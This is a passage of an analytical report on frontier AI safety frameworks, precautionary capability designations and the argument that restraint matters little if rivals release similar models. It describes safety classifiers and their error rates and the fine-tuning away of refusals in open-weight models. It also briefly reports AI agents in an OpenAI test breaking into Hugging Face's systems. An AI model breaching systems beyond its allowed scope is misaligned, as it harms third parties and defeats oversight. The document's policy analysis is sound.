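# The argument that restricting a dangerous AI model achieves little if rivals will release one like it

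## What precautionary designation is and what it costs a developer with close rivals

Before release, companies that build the most capable AI models test whether each new one could do dangerous things, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. Most of the large developers have published rules that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A company makes a precautionary designation when its tests leave it unsure whether a model has reached a threshold and it decides to treat the model as though it had. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made one in May 2025, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has made several since.

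A designation takes time and money, and it restricts a product while other companies are trying to sell similar ones. People who agree that the models are dangerous disagree about whether designation does much good when competitors are only a few months behind.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first of these rulebooks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Other companies followed, including OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. This report calls them all "safety frameworks". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests AI models and first proposed the idea of such frameworks.

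A developer first works out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe. Most frameworks settle on the same few routes: biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The developer then writes a threshold for each route. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's nearest equivalent covers models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

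Then testers try to get the model to show the ability. If they succeed, the company has to put safeguards in place before releasing the model. Some safeguards limit what users can do with the model, such as training it to refuse, filtering parts of conversations, and banning suspicious accounts. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to wait, at least on paper. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. OpenAI also has a higher threshold, "Critical", at which safeguards apply while the model is still in development.

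All of this uses ability as a stand-in for risk, as Pistillo (2025) points out in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*. The company measures what the model can do, not the chance of an attack, and presumes that past a certain level of ability, the danger is unacceptable without protection. This is a reasonable shortcut, and probably the only practical one. But the risk to the world depends on which other models people can get, as well as on what this one can do. Most of the dispute about acting alone comes from this difference between a model's ability and the overall risk.

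### Why the tests often leave the answer open

A threshold describes what a malicious novice could accomplish in the real world with a model's help. Nobody can test this directly, so testers use proxies such as exam questions about laboratory work, timed quizzes, simulated tasks, and the impressions of experts who spend a few hours with the model. A score of 60% on a virology exam, for example, doesn't establish whether the model has crossed the threshold.

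The scores can also be too low or too high. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more capability than the testers saw. A model that can browse the web may look up the answers, which inflates its score. Pistillo also gathers complaints from several researchers that the thresholds are too loosely worded to work as triggers. One complaint is that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" means in OpenAI's 2023 framework. The current phrase, "meaningful counterfactual assistance", is not obviously more precise.

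These problems are worst for models near the threshold, where the answer matters. A model that fails the easy tasks is clearly below it, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) concedes that determining where a model stands takes longer as models get close. The model may be ready to release before the company has an answer, so the company needs a default, and Anthropic had written one into its policy. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained that the higher standard applies to a model that reaches the threshold and also to one that the company has not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

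### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

Anthropic ranks its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL), and until May 2025 it had released every model under ASL-2, the baseline. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had shown some improvement on proxy tasks for biological weapons work, but the company judged it far enough below the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic decided then that it would launch its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if tests hadn't settled whether the model needed it, partly to have the protections ready early and partly to start finding their faults.

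Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved in a fundamentally different way from any model they had tried. None of this showed that the model could significantly help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic said only that it could not "rule out" the need for ASL-3, and that it might go back to ASL-2 if further testing showed that ASL-3 was unnecessary. It did not extend this caution to Claude Sonnet 4, which improved less on the same tests and which the company judged was not close to the threshold.

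Under ASL-3, separate AI models called classifiers scanned what users typed and what Opus 4 wrote, and blocked a narrow range of material about biological weapons. The company also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which should make it harder to steal a file as large as the weights.

OpenAI took the same step two months later with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code by itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is candid that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the High threshold for biology. The test results show why a verdict was hard to reach:

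- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, picked ten very hard biology questions that turn on searching the literature. The agent answered four. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5.
- On hard virology questions that o3 usually failed, the agent failed as well.
- On a test of fixing broken laboratory protocols, it beat OpenAI's earlier models but fell short of the median expert's 42%.
- Seven invited experts thought it could greatly speed up graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

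OpenAI also had contractors with science or engineering backgrounds, but none in biology, take timed quizzes on producing two dangerous agents, once with ordinary search tools and once with ChatGPT Agent. With ChatGPT Agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on the first agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the second. The study could have missed a modest boost, because the groups numbered between 33 and 48 and OpenAI had designed it to detect only a large effect. A modest boost may be what matters if many people receive it.

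The trend in capabilities was the deciding factor. OpenAI's earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and the company reasoned that several small gains, none alarming on its own, could together push a model past it. OpenAI gave the same precautionary reason for treating its next major model, GPT-5-thinking, as High.

In December 2025, OpenAI extended this reasoning to models it had not finished. It announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it would plan and evaluate "as though each new model could reach" High for cybersecurity. High means that a model can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using previously undiscovered flaws, or can meaningfully assist a complex, stealthy intrusion into a company or an industrial site. OpenAI again cited a trend as evidence. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges,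 in which the player breaks into a practice system, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

OpenAI treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model named Astra. Less than four weeks later, after Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, the company confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days after that, with extra safeguards and with the most advanced cyber abilities open only to a small group, so even the highest designation need not keep a model off the market for long.

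### What the developer pays

Delay is the drawback people notice first. OpenAI held up parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. It also stopped some frontier training for two weeks, but that pause was not due to the designation. It followed a separate incident in which AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later in the year, Anthropic chose a longer delay, although no incident had forced it to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably it behaves as its makers intend).

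The safeguards also turn away legitimate requests. OpenAI published figures for the monitor that decides whether ChatGPT Agent may show a user an answer about biology. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material, but 35% of what it flagged was safe. The rate of mistaken flags should be lower for ordinary users because everyday traffic is easier than that test set, but OpenAI knowingly tuned the system to catch more dangerous material even if that meant blocking safe uses.

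OpenAI warned that false alarms from Astra's checks might slow, pause or stop work with no obvious link to cybersecurity, especially long-running tasks. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but if a business reaches the model through its own software, the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions will also block some of the work that agencies and companies do to fix their own security weaknesses.

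Both companies try to soften this by vetting customers and lifting some restrictions for those who pass. Vetting helps large and well-connected customers most. Anthropic's exemptions went to organisations that had a record of compliance and an existing relationship with the company, so they do little for a new biotech firm with six employees.

Staff and computing time should be easier to count. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles, just inside the 5–10% its standard had anticipated. Many of them would have worked there anyway, so the figure overstates what the designation added. The classifiers also use computing power beyond what the model needs, an overhead Anthropic calls "moderate".

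The last cost is lost customers, and the evidence for it is the thinnest because companies publish error rates and headcounts more readily than lost contracts. A security team whose job keeps stopping halfway has good reason to try another company's model, and to stay with it if it is about as good and interrupts less. How much a developer loses this way depends almost entirely on whether such a model exists.

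### How close the rivals are

At the end of 2026, a developer usually has close rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the field. Meta, xAI and Amazon also build large models in the United States, and DeepSeek and others compete with them in China. DeepSeek is a special case in this argument because it publishes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can probably remove the safeguards from such a model with a little further training, and the developer cannot recall it.

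Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the November 2026 essay disclosing the six-week delay that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the full passage, in which he adds that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. These are one competitor's estimates, and Amodei had a reason to stress how tight the race is, since a close race makes his own company's delay look more generous. If a developer led by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. Some developers have responded to this pressure by adding a marginal-risk clause to their frameworks, which lets them lower their safeguards because of what rivals have released.

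Unilateral restraint means holding a model back when rivals have not agreed to do the same. The objection to it is that if a rival will soon offer a comparable model with weaker safeguards, anyone set on misuse only has to wait a few months or switch. Total risk would then stay about the same, and the developer that held back would lose time, money and customers while protecting almost nobody.

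## The case that holding a model back changes little

Set out in steps, the objection runs like this:

1. Soon after a developer holds back a dangerous model, a rival will release a comparable one with weaker safeguards.
2. People who want to misuse such a model will switch to the rival's.
3. So holding the model back averts little harm.
4. Holding it back is costly, both to the developer and to everyone who would have put the model to good use.
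5. So holding it back is not worth the cost.

Most of this argument is empirical. It predicts that a rival will release a comparable model, that it will do so soon, and that its safeguards will be weaker. Any of these predictions could be wrong; the rival might need two years, for example, or might guard its model just as carefully. The argument also assumes that criminals and hostile states would switch to the rival's model, which depends on how they choose their tools. The cost of restraint could be calculated from companies' accounts, but they publish few of the relevant figures. If all these claims are true, restraint does prevent little harm, and simple arithmetic can give a rough estimate of how much.

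The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a developer should judge restraint by its counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happens if it holds the model back and what would have happened otherwise. Some people reject this and think a developer is responsible for its own model whatever its rivals do. Someone who accepts it still has to compare the harm averted with the cost, and preventing a small part of a very large harm can outweigh a big commercial loss.

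### Who has argued this about AI

An early version of the argument appears in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*. EleutherAI's volunteers were building an open copy of GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, and they called it "futile" to try to keep the technology from bad actors. Anyone with enough money could build something similar, they wrote, and OpenAI itself had estimated its lead at about six months at best. They thought more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because "the only secret was that it was possible". But they would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do. They were confident partly because GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed, and the developer of the first model of its kind would not have that reassurance.

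OpenAI used a related argument for releasing the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could make it. They trained away its refusals and trained it further on biology and hacking tasks. The resulting model still did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its High threshold. In biology it generally beat the open-weight models already available from Chinese developers, though often only slightly. On most of the biology tests, an existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before its extra training.

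The team concluded that the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" and said this finding contributed to the decision to go ahead. The comparison probably overstates the gap between OpenAI's model and its rivals, since the team trained only OpenAI's model for malicious use. OpenAI also had stronger evidence than a developer who has to forecast a rival's release, because anyone could already download the rival models.

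Anthropic's leaders have applied the argument to what they expect rivals to do. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". He added that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark also quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company blames a "collective action problem" and writes that, for society, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole".

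Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, gave his own views in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He recalled that declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company" and would have had "little discernible public benefit", because the old rules would then have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone.

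Kaplan and Karnofsky were both talking about pausing development, which is about the most demanding form of restraint. Anthropic still plans to keep its filters against biological weapons and its existing security controls regardless of what other companies do, and Karnofsky counts the work on those filters as a partial success. A person can accept the argument against a pause without accepting it against a filter, because a company gives up far less by keeping a filter, although rivals are likely to behave the same way in both cases.

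In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) grant that a company might well ask why it should pay for safeguards that "don't make the world appreciably safer". But they doubt that companies can tell when safeguards make so little difference.

### Why at least one rival is likely to release

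Suppose a developer has six rivals able to build a comparable model, and each would release it with weak safeguards with probability 0.3. If they decide independently, the chance that all six hold back is 0.7^6, or about 0.12. The chance that at least one releases is therefore about 0.88, even though each rival is more likely than not to hold back. To bring the chance of a release below one half, each would have to hold back with a probability of about 0.9.

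The same thing can happen among people who all want what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member estimates the step's value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. If the step is bad and each of N members has a chance p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

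In Bostrom and colleagues' main example, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of the step is −1. Each member then has about a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and with four members the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. They compare this "unilateralist's curse" to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. One of their historical cases is the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept quiet. In the 1970s the staff of a magazine called the *Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

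Developers with a model near a capability threshold are in much the same position. They can honestly disagree about what the test results mean, so the developer with the most optimistic interpretation is likely to release first. Bostrom and colleagues assumed that nobody was acting out of self-interest, so commercial pressure makes the problem worse.

The figure of 0.88 is probably too high for six rivals who each have a 0.3 chance of releasing, because real developers don't decide independently. They read each other's research and face many of the same laws. If all six always made the same decision, the chance of a release would be 0.3. The true chance is presumably between 0.3 and 0.88, and an agreement among the developers could lower it further.

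*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse need not be a problem for people who allow for the chance that they are wrong. Bostrom and colleagues accept a version of this. In another of their examples, the ideal rule for four people is that each acts only if their own estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises a different concession in their paper, that history does not clearly favour people who conform over people who act alone.

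Neither criticism much weakens the argument about AI models, which depends only on some rival releasing a similar model, wisely or not. But the unilateralist's curse is an awkward reason for a developer to give for releasing, because Bostrom and colleagues take it as a reason for everyone who could act alone to be slower to do so.

### How much harm restraint averts

Suppose that releasing the model without restrictions would cause h units of extra harm in each of the T months that matter. If the developer has no rivals, holding the model back prevents hT units of harm.

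Now suppose that with probability q a rival releases a comparable model with weak safeguards, after a lag of L months, and that a share s of the misuse then moves to the rival's model. The harm averted is

h[(1 − q)T + q(L + (1 − s)(T − L))].

The term (1 − q)T covers the case where no rival releases a similar model and restraint works for the whole period. The rest covers the case where a rival does release one, so restraint works fully for the first L months and afterwards only on the share of misuse, 1 − s, that doesn't move to the rival's model.

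Suppose that, over a 24-month period, there is a 90% chance that a rival releases a similar model, that the release would come after four months, and that 80% of misuse would then switch to it. Restraint averts 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 months' worth of harm from the case where no rival releases a model, plus 0.9 × (4 + 0.2 × 20) = 7.2 months' worth from the case where one does. The total is 9.6 months out of 24, or 40%. These inputs are only illustrative, though a four-month lag is close to Amodei's estimate for the leading American companies. The table shows how the result changes with different inputs.

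| Assumptions, over 24 months | q | L | s | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival release is likely and most misuse switches | 0.9 | 4 | 0.8 | 40% |
| A rival release is likely and all misuse switches | 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| A rival release is certain and all misuse switches | 1 | 4 | 1 | 17% |
| As in the first row, but the rival needs a year | 0.9 | 12 | 0.8 | 64% |

The formula can be rearranged to give the share of harm averted as 1 − q × s × (1 − L/T). Restraint is nearly useless only if q, s and (1 − L/T) are all close to 1, which means the rival almost certainly releases, almost all misuse switches to the rival's model, and the lag is short compared with the period that matters. In the first row of the table, the three factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.83. Each looks bad for restraint, but their product is about 0.6, so restraint still averts about 40% of the harm. People who believe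 that restraint changes little often have good evidence that one factor is high and assume that the other two are.

The share averted depends heavily on the period chosen. If a rival's release is certain and everyone switches, that share is L/T, so a four-month lag averts 17% over two years but only 7% over five. Someone who thinks that a model should never come out has the long period in mind. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people inside both companies have such worries.

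The dangerous period can also be short if defenders can make the model less dangerous. Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model, which is very good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. They were to find and fix flaws in their own code before "the model, or another one like it, becomes widely available" (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*). So a developer can hold a model back even if it expects a rival to catch up. If the organisations could fix most of the serious flaws within eight months, a rival's four-month lag would cover half of the dangerous period, even if every attacker switched to the rival's model as soon as it appeared.

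### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed, but the developer's decision may change it. If other developers follow the example, so that the chance of a weakly guarded release falls from 90% to 60%, the 40% in the first row of the table becomes 60%. If they instead hurry and catch up in two months, the 40% falls to 34%. Karnofsky expects some companies to hurry, writing that several that are not far behind would see a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". Companies may also follow a bad example. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will treat Anthropic's revised policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

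Rivals may also depend on the leader for some of their progress. They can train on the outputs of a released model, or learn from its existence what is possible. If so, holding a model back slows them down too. If the lag grew from four months to eight for this reason, the 40% would become 52%. EleutherAI's remark about the only secret also supports holding back, because if publishing the GPT-3 paper did nearly all of the damage, OpenAI could have averted much of it, at least for a while, by not publishing.

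The formula's treatment of harm is a cruder simplification. It covers only harm that moves from one model to another, as when a criminal changes supplier. Harm to a model's own users doesn't move this way. Williams and colleagues point out that if two companies' chatbots give dangerous medical advice, more people hear it than if one does.

### The same argument about weapons

Politicians used this argument to defend arms sales long before anyone applied it to AI. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, warning in 2002 that if Britain stopped, "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". The Trump administration made the same argument in 2019, after Congress voted to halt weapons sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Defense One's *'If We Don't Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will' Is a Myth*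 (2023).

Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), calls this the "inconsequence argument". His main example comes from Philip Hammond, who as British foreign secretary had to explain why riot police in Hong Kong had used British tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. Hammond thought it "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought the gas from the United States.

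Christensen distinguishes the claim that a sale made no difference from the claim that the evidence beforehand showed it probably wouldn't. He imagines an exporter who has good reason to think that no other supplier will match the offer, sells anyway, and later learns that others were offering the same weapons all along. The sale made no difference, but the exporter wasn't justified in relying on that. A developer deciding whether to hold back a new model usually has to choose before it knows what rivals will do, so the strength of its defence for releasing the model depends on the quality of its forecast.

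He also thinks a seller should start by presuming the opposite. Buyers usually have a reason for picking one supplier over another, such as price or quality, so losing that supplier probably leaves them worse off. An extra seller can also push down prices, which lets an oppressive government buy more weapons than it otherwise could. Both points apply at least partly to AI. A criminal who prefers the leading model presumably finds it better or easier to use, and would lose some of that advantage by switching.

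The arms trade offers some evidence about how easily buyers switch suppliers. *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (Stimson Center, 2023) lists what ties a government to its supplier. An air force with American jets needs American spare parts, training and maintenance. Jets from another country may not work with its existing equipment, and the United States may be paying part of the bill. Governments therefore accept narrow restrictions more readily than a full embargo, which may force them to buy elsewhere. Buyers of small arms can switch more easily because many countries make similar weapons.

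AI models look more like rifles than fighter jets, since switching to another model may take only a new account. Williams and colleagues note, however, that misusers might not know which model would help them, or might struggle to run an open-weight one. A filter that blocks only questions about weapons is close to a full embargo for someone who wants a weapon, even though it restricts most customers very little. The arms trade therefore gives some reason to doubt that everyone would switch models, but much less reason to think that few would.

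### When a small share is still worth having

Averting 17% of a harm can matter a great deal if the harm is large enough. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is meant to cover events at least as bad as COVID-19. Suppose an unrestricted release would add a one-in-a-thousand chance, over two years, of a pandemic that kills ten million people, for an expected toll of 10,000 deaths. Holding the model back would avert about 1,700 of those deaths on the most pessimistic assumptions in the table, and 4,000 on the least pessimistic of the four-month assumptions. Few people would call either number small, or think that a few months of lost sales outweighed it.

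The one in a thousand is invented, though, and no developer knows the real figure. A company that designates a model as dangerous as a precaution has not established that it is. If the true figure is one in a million, restraint averts one or two expected deaths on the bleakest assumptions, and the losses it causes could easily be greater. They include lost research as well as lost sales. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it routed riskier questions about biology, chemistry and computer security to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that this would divert some legitimate research too, because Anthropic had chosen to be "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

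With no rivals, holding a model back is worthwhile whenever the expected harm from releasing it is greater than the benefits given up. If rivals' releases mean that holding it back averts only a sixth of that harm, the expected harm has to be more than six times those benefits. That is a much stricter condition, but a factor of six is small compared with the uncertainty about the harm itself, where reasonable estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand. Two people who agree completely about the rivals can therefore still disagree about whether to hold the model back, often because one thinks the model is far more dangerous.

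In the bleakest case, where a rival's release is certain and all misuse switches to the rival's model, all the benefit of restraint comes in the first four months. After that, restraint prevents no harm but still costs money. A developer who accepted every premise would then have a reason to drop its restrictions once the rival's model was out, but not to release without them on the first day. However, those first months are also when having the best model on the market is worth the most.

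## Company rules that refer to rivals' models

Several companies allow themselves to relax their safeguards once a rival releases a weakly guarded model. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to what competitors' models could already do.

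Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote rules that let them lower required safeguards in response to rivals' models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made comparison with rivals' models part of the test for whether a model is dangerous, so a rival's release can mean that the safeguards are never required.

### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Absolute risk is the total risk of harm, whoever contributes to it, and marginal risk is what one model adds to a stated baseline. Companies mostly work with marginal risk because absolute risk is hard to estimate. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little data on them. Companies can much more easily test whether people do better at a task with a model than without it, as OpenAI did with its timed quizzes for contractors.

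But "without the model" can mean with no AI at all, with the tools of some past year, with the company's last model, or with whatever rivals now offer. In 2024, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the previous version.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes a company's threshold. In an invented example, a small group with basic training in biology has a 13% chance of making a dangerous agent with help from a new model that has no safeguards. The company treats a model as past its threshold if it adds more than 5 percentage points to the group's chance of success.

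| Baseline | Chance of success without the new model | What the new model adds | Past the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 11 points | Yes |
| The models of 2023 | 3% | 10 points | Yes |
| The company's last model | 10% | 3 points | No |
| A rival's unguarded model | 12% | 1 point | No |

The model is the same in every row, and a group that uses it has the same 13% chance. The company's verdict can still change if its baseline rises with each new release, but not if the baseline is fixed, for example at the models of 2023. If every new model were one point more helpful than the last, ten releases would add ten points without any of them crossing the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, warned in June 2025 that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep", and suggested that they harmonise their practices. Its report is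 one of two works that Williams and colleagues cite for the fixed baseline.

Fixed baselines also have a drawback, because they become outdated. Before long, nearly every model will be more helpful than the tools of 2021, and a company that kept that baseline could end up guarding a model that is less helpful than one anyone can download for free. This is the best reason to let the baseline move.

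Safety rules in other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but usually in a different way. In European transport regulation, a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A train builder has to match good existing trains, whereas a marginal-risk clause lets an AI developer compare its model with a bad existing one. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

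The aviation example is a little unfair to AI companies. One airline's maintenance protects its own passengers however badly another airline behaves. But a terrorist can choose which AI model to use, and the victims have no say, so a rival's negligence can undo some of a careful developer's work. Williams and colleagues mention a closer precedent from biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working with a virus that several others already hold may add relatively little risk. However, those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, and AI developers mostly don't.

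### From open-weight models to company policy

The term "marginal risk" entered the AI debate largely through an argument about open-weight models. Critics of open release were pointing to harmful things that such models could help people do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied that this evidence was incomplete. They argued that a fair assessment had to ask how much risk an open model added beyond that of closed models and ordinary technology such as search engines, and that most existing studies hadn't done so.

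Marginal risk was a standard for researchers and policymakers to use in judging evidence. In company frameworks it became a rule for deciding how much protection a developer's own product needs, and the developer has a financial interest in the answer. This use also makes the choice of baseline more important, but many statements about marginal risk don't specify one. The title of Alaga and Chen's 2025 workshop paper, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, refers to this problem. Williams and colleagues cite the paper for the option of comparing a current model with those available in 2023.

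OpenAI relied on a comparison with rivals' models when it decided to publish the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. This falls somewhere between the two uses, because the company was deciding whether to publish a model, not whether to remove protections from one.

### Anthropic: from an emergency exception to a general one

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, contained an exception for an "extreme emergency". The company gave the example of a "clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped. If AI would also be useful for the defence, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

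That exception resembles a wartime power more than it does the argument about rivals. It would have let Anthropic build something stronger to stop the other developer. A competitor with merely worse filters would not have come close to triggering it.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, went much further. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed "a serious risk for the world". The stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The case for relaxing was now that Anthropic's own restraint would no longer achieve much, whereas in 2023 it had been that Anthropic might need to act against the rival.

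The company attached two duties to the lower safeguards: it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and it would "invest significantly" in making the case to the US government for regulation. The second duty makes sense, since a company that thinks it cannot lower the risk alone should look for someone who can. But the lower safeguards did not depend on the government taking any action.

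Anthropic could also invoke the clause based only on a forecast that a rival would soon reach the threshold, and it set no standard of proof for that forecast. It did not promise to stay safer than the rival, so the clause set no limit on how far Anthropic could weaken its safeguards.

Anthropic kept this wording in version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025. Eight days later it made its first precautionary designation, releasing Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections. The policy at that time allowed Anthropic to lower the safeguards if a rival's conduct met the conditions. The clause remained until Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

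### OpenAI: four conditions and a side door

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had nothing on rivals' models. The company added a section headed "Marginal risk" in April 2025, in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The section applies if another leading developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires of itself in that capability area, so a rival's unguarded biology model would not excuse weaker protection against hacking. It set four conditions:

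- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI gives the reason as avoiding "a race to the bottom on safety".

These terms are the strictest in the six frameworks, but some are weaker than they look. OpenAI defines severe harm as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A change could therefore meet the second condition even if it made attacks with dozens of victims more likely, as long as it did not also raise the chance of much larger ones. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any filter would count as "more protective".

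Confirmation may be the hardest condition to meet. Williams and colleagues point out, citing Opus 4, that developers struggle to say whether their own models have crossed a threshold. A rival's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare with OpenAI's. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders cannot find all of them by probing a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models, and such evaluations would help, but a reckless company is unlikely to volunteer for them. An open-weight release is probably the easiest to confirm, because OpenAI can download the model, remove its refusals and test it for as long as it needs.

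OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the new version, describes the trigger as a rival that "releases a high-risk system". The full text also covers a system that the rival has only developed. The difference could matter because outsiders can't misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it, so such a model gives little reason to relax protections against misuse. Fortune (2025) reported objections to the clause the day after publication.

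Rivals' models also matter in a less-noticed part of the same framework. Before OpenAI releases a High-capability model, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The panel considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", which it estimates by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. None of the four conditions applies here, so OpenAI doesn't have to confirm anything rigorously, tell the public, or keep stronger safeguards than the rival. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether this factor should make the panel stricter or more lenient. A panel member could reason that rivals have already made the world dangerous, so OpenAI should add as little risk as possible, or that they have made OpenAI's contribution unimportant.

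OpenAI's thresholds mostly don't depend on what rivals release. The biology threshold uses a fixed baseline of 2021. For AI research, OpenAI asks whether the model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. Under either definition, a rival's release cannot move a model out of the High category and can only change what OpenAI thinks the category requires.

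### Google DeepMind: conditional adoption, then conditional security

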